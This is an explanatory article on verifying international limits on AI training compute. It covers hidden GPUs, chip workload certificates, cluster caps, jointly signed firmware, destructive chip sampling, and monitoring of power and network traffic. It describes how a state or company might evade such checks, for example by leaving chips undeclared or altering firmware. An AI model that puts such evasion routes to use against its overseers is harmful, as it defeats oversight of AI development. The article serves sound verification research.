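Leaving chips undeclared is a simpler way to cheat. If the company declared 20,000 of its 29,000 GPUs, their meters would correctly show 6.9 × 10^25 operations, well below the cap. The other 9,000 could complete the whole run alone in about 320 days. Improving the meters on the declared chips would not reveal this.

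*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. It cites an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 9,000 hidden GPUs would fall just below that size.

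Lowering the cap would make hidden chips harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and they would draw about 3 megawatts. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, a treaty would have to lower its cap. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors know about, because inspectors who no longer trust the monitoring can have the power cut off.

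### Six ways to check a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest plan for combining these checks. The team, mostly from the research organization RAND, reviewed earlier proposals and interviewed 18 experts. They considered only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as the 29,000-GPU run. They assumed that a state's chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers might all help it cheat.

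In their scheme, the owner first declares its data centers and what it has used them for. The inspector then has to establish that the declared jobs really took place, that they followed the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the scheme is as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of methods, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

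| Layer | How it could reveal a run above the cap | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Chips sign a record of each job | A state or its supplier may defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Nobody has a reliable way to reconstruct the job from the data |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show more work than the owner declared | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
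| Whistleblower programs | Staff report a secret run | A few loyal people may be enough to carry it out |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts contradict each other | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the run | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The chip's own records would be the most precise. Baker and colleagues outline a "workload certificate", which would extend attestation from the firmware to the job:

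1. The owner loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data.
2. Approved software on the host and the GPU compares this declaration with the code and data while the job runs.
3. The chip signs a certificate stating, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data.
4. The chip adds one to a permanent count of its certificates, so the inspector will notice if the owner withholds one.

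Step 2 is the hard part, because an owner could disguise model weights as something else. It would also require a large change to Nvidia's software, since GSP-RM does not handle the calculations. The host's operating system would need approval too.

### Limiting how many chips work together

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers signed reports on AI jobs, checks on how a cluster is connected, location checks, and expiring licenses. The cluster checks are directly relevant to the cap because a company that can connect fewer chips takes longer to reach it. With at most 10,000 H100s working together, the 100-day run would take about 290 days.

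The paper describes two ways to impose such a limit. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. This is simple, but chips in large clusters regularly fail, so operators need a secure way to replace them. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip that tries to connect and blocks connections beyond a set number. A regulator could raise or lower that number later, but an attacker might do the same.

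Either version would be easier to enforce if the chips encrypted the data they exchanged, because a chip without the right key could not join the cluster. Workshop participants thought that chips after the H100 might encrypt NVLink traffic anyway, for confidential computing. Blackwell chips do, but Nvidia has not used this encryption to limit cluster size.

### How secure the chip would have to be

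According to both studies, existing chips probably could not withstand a determined state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes three kinds of opponent. A minimally adversarial owner spends little on cheating and is very afraid of discovery. A covert one will spend a lot but still wants to avoid discovery, while an open one does not care about being discovered. A government that remained in a treaty while breaking it would be covert, so chips that reveal tampering could be very useful to inspectors even if they cannot prevent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making tampering detectable in this way and compares the approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

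Manufacturers did not design today's chips to protect their records from an owner who can take the chips apart, so workshop participants wanted researchers to retest existing components against such an owner. Participants also preferred methods that engineers could add to chips already in use, since a new design may take years to reach production while the number of chips without it keeps growing.

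Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips themselves. They point out that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of major companies, including Nvidia's secure boot. In their interviews, security experts said that chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Flaws in permanent hardware would also be expensive to correct, since replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

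The complaint that Nvidia's GPUs lack a dedicated security module needs some qualification, since Hopper and later chips have the FSP. A usage meter would probably still depend on GSP-RM, because the FSP does not manage the GPU during operation.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon. They expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

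### Whose signature would a rival accept?

Even if owners could not tamper with a meter, inspectors would still have to trust the manufacturer. If Chinese inspectors visited an American data center that used Nvidia GPUs, for example, the US government could press Nvidia, an American company, to sign firmware that reports half the true number of operations. This firmware would still pass attestation as genuine, because Nvidia also publishes the values that inspectors check it against.

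If American inspectors visited a Chinese data center with the same GPUs, they would have less reason to doubt the reports. Their hosts would worry instead that the firmware might contain a hidden way to spy on the data center or shut it down. China's internet regulator has already raised this suspicion about the H20.

One remedy is for both governments to sign the firmware, so that neither could change it alone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that chips could reject any update to the monitoring system unless several countries had approved it. This would be hard to do on chips already sold, because their permanent boot code checks for Nvidia's signature. Nvidia could release firmware that also required a Chinese signature for later updates, but it could then sign another release without that requirement. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and transferring its authority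 to the inspector. Nvidia advertises key revocation for the H100, but its public documents do not show whether the chip could accept a key from anyone else.

Joint signing would also slow repairs. If Nvidia found a security hole, it could not fix the chips until Beijing had signed the new firmware, and Beijing might refuse because it distrusted the change or because its own spies were using the hole. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a related idea, in which several governments must sign before a large training run can begin, and rates it speculative. It found no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen when one government fails to respond.

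A government should also want to read the source code of any firmware it signs. With a reproducible build, both sides would compile that code with the same tools and settings and get identical files. They could then compare the file's digest with the one in a chip's attestation report. If Nvidia had added a secret function to the shipped version, the digests would differ.

Nvidia's current firmware would be hard for two governments to review because it is closed, encrypted and very large. They would also have to trust the compiler, which could insert a back door that does not appear in the source code. A small metering program, separate from the rest of the firmware, would be much easier to review. To protect trade secrets, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* similarly suggests publishing the monitoring mechanism without the rest of the chip's design.

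A matching digest still proves little if the chip is compromised, because malicious boot code could report the approved digest while running something else. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. The inspectors would compare the images with the declared design and check that design for back doors. A modern chip can have around 100 layers, so this would be slow unless several laboratories worked on different layers at once.

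The sample would not have to be very large. If the owner had altered 1 percent of the 29,000 GPUs, testing 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them, if the test always recognized an alteration. The inspectors would destroy about $9 million worth of H100s. A back door in Nvidia's standard design would be in every chip, so finding it would depend on the quality of the examination, not on the size of the sample.

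Nvidia would lose more than the hardware if Chinese laboratories could study its chips in this way. A neutral laboratory might reduce that risk, but both governments would have to trust it. Export controls offer a chance to practice some of these inspections under less pressure. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which they see as a trial for future AI agreements. They caution that these checks would detect violations but not enforce anything.

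### Huawei's chips raise the same doubts

American inspectors would face the manufacturer problem at a Chinese data center that used Ascend, a line of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes how one model, the Ascend 910A, starts up. Like an H100, it has a secret key set in its fuses at the factory, and at each start it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.

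Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich wrote new firmware that adds confidential computing to the 910A without changing the hardware. Before an AI model runs, the firmware blocks the host from accessing the memory the model uses. It then checks that the programs for each step are the ones the model's provider approved, in the approved order. These protections slowed a small language model by 0.91 percent and a version of Llama 3 by 0.028 percent.

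ASCEND-CC comes closer than Nvidia's attestation to the workload certificates that a treaty would need, because it checks programs as well as firmware. It shows that a manufacturer can add at least some checks on programs to an existing AI chip with little loss of speed. But it relies on the model's provider to want the check to succeed and to supply an honest list of programs, and a company hiding a training run would do neither.

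The design also assumes that the chip is trustworthy and the host is not. An American inspector could not trust Huawei's chips in this way, since Huawei could sign firmware that left operations out of the count, just as Nvidia could. This symmetry may at least help negotiators, because the United States could hardly demand to read Huawei's firmware and examine its chips while refusing to let China do the same with Nvidia's.

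### Measuring from outside

With separate monitoring devices, inspectors would not have to rely on either company's signature. Both governments could examine a device together, watch it being made, seal it and keep it disconnected from the internet. Baker and colleagues consider this easier than securing the AI chip, because the device can be slow and simple and does not have to compete with other products on performance.

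Choosing where to place the device involves a compromise. The links between GPUs, and between a GPU and its memory, carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of Nvidia's most advanced hardware. The links between servers are slower, around 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to reach, but less of the job can be observed there. If each of the 3,600 servers in the example used its link fully for 100 days, the recordings would still fill about 3 billion one-terabyte drives. That is too much to keep, so the devices would have to record random samples or analyze the data as it passed.

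*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to monitor only the links between a data center and the outside world. A device would fingerprint all the traffic, and a secure cluster that the inspector trusts would later compare the fingerprints with the data, without showing the data to the inspector. This would not directly stop a secret training run inside the building, but would make the finished model harder to get out.

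Sensors that measure a site's power use don't read its data. An inspector could rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on trusted chips, estimate how much power all the declared work should have needed, and compare the estimate with the sensor readings. At about 1 kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, a site that declared work for 20,000 H100s but ran 29,000 would draw 9 megawatts more than expected. A company that added a few percent of extra work to its declared jobs might escape notice.

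*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a November 2026 experiment that tested a finer version of this idea. Researchers recorded the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, served them to users and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings contained training hidden in work that the owner had supposedly declared as serving. The experiment used a single GPU fitted with special sensors, so its results may not carry over to a data center where thousands of chips share the work and the owner has months to practice hiding training.

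The guarantee processor has had more trouble getting past the prototype stage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expected its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. According to an undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, projects to build it received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early version that month. The post says that the technology was not ready for use and that no projects were active when it was written. It attributes this to the cost of the work and the lack of buyers with a reason to pay for it.
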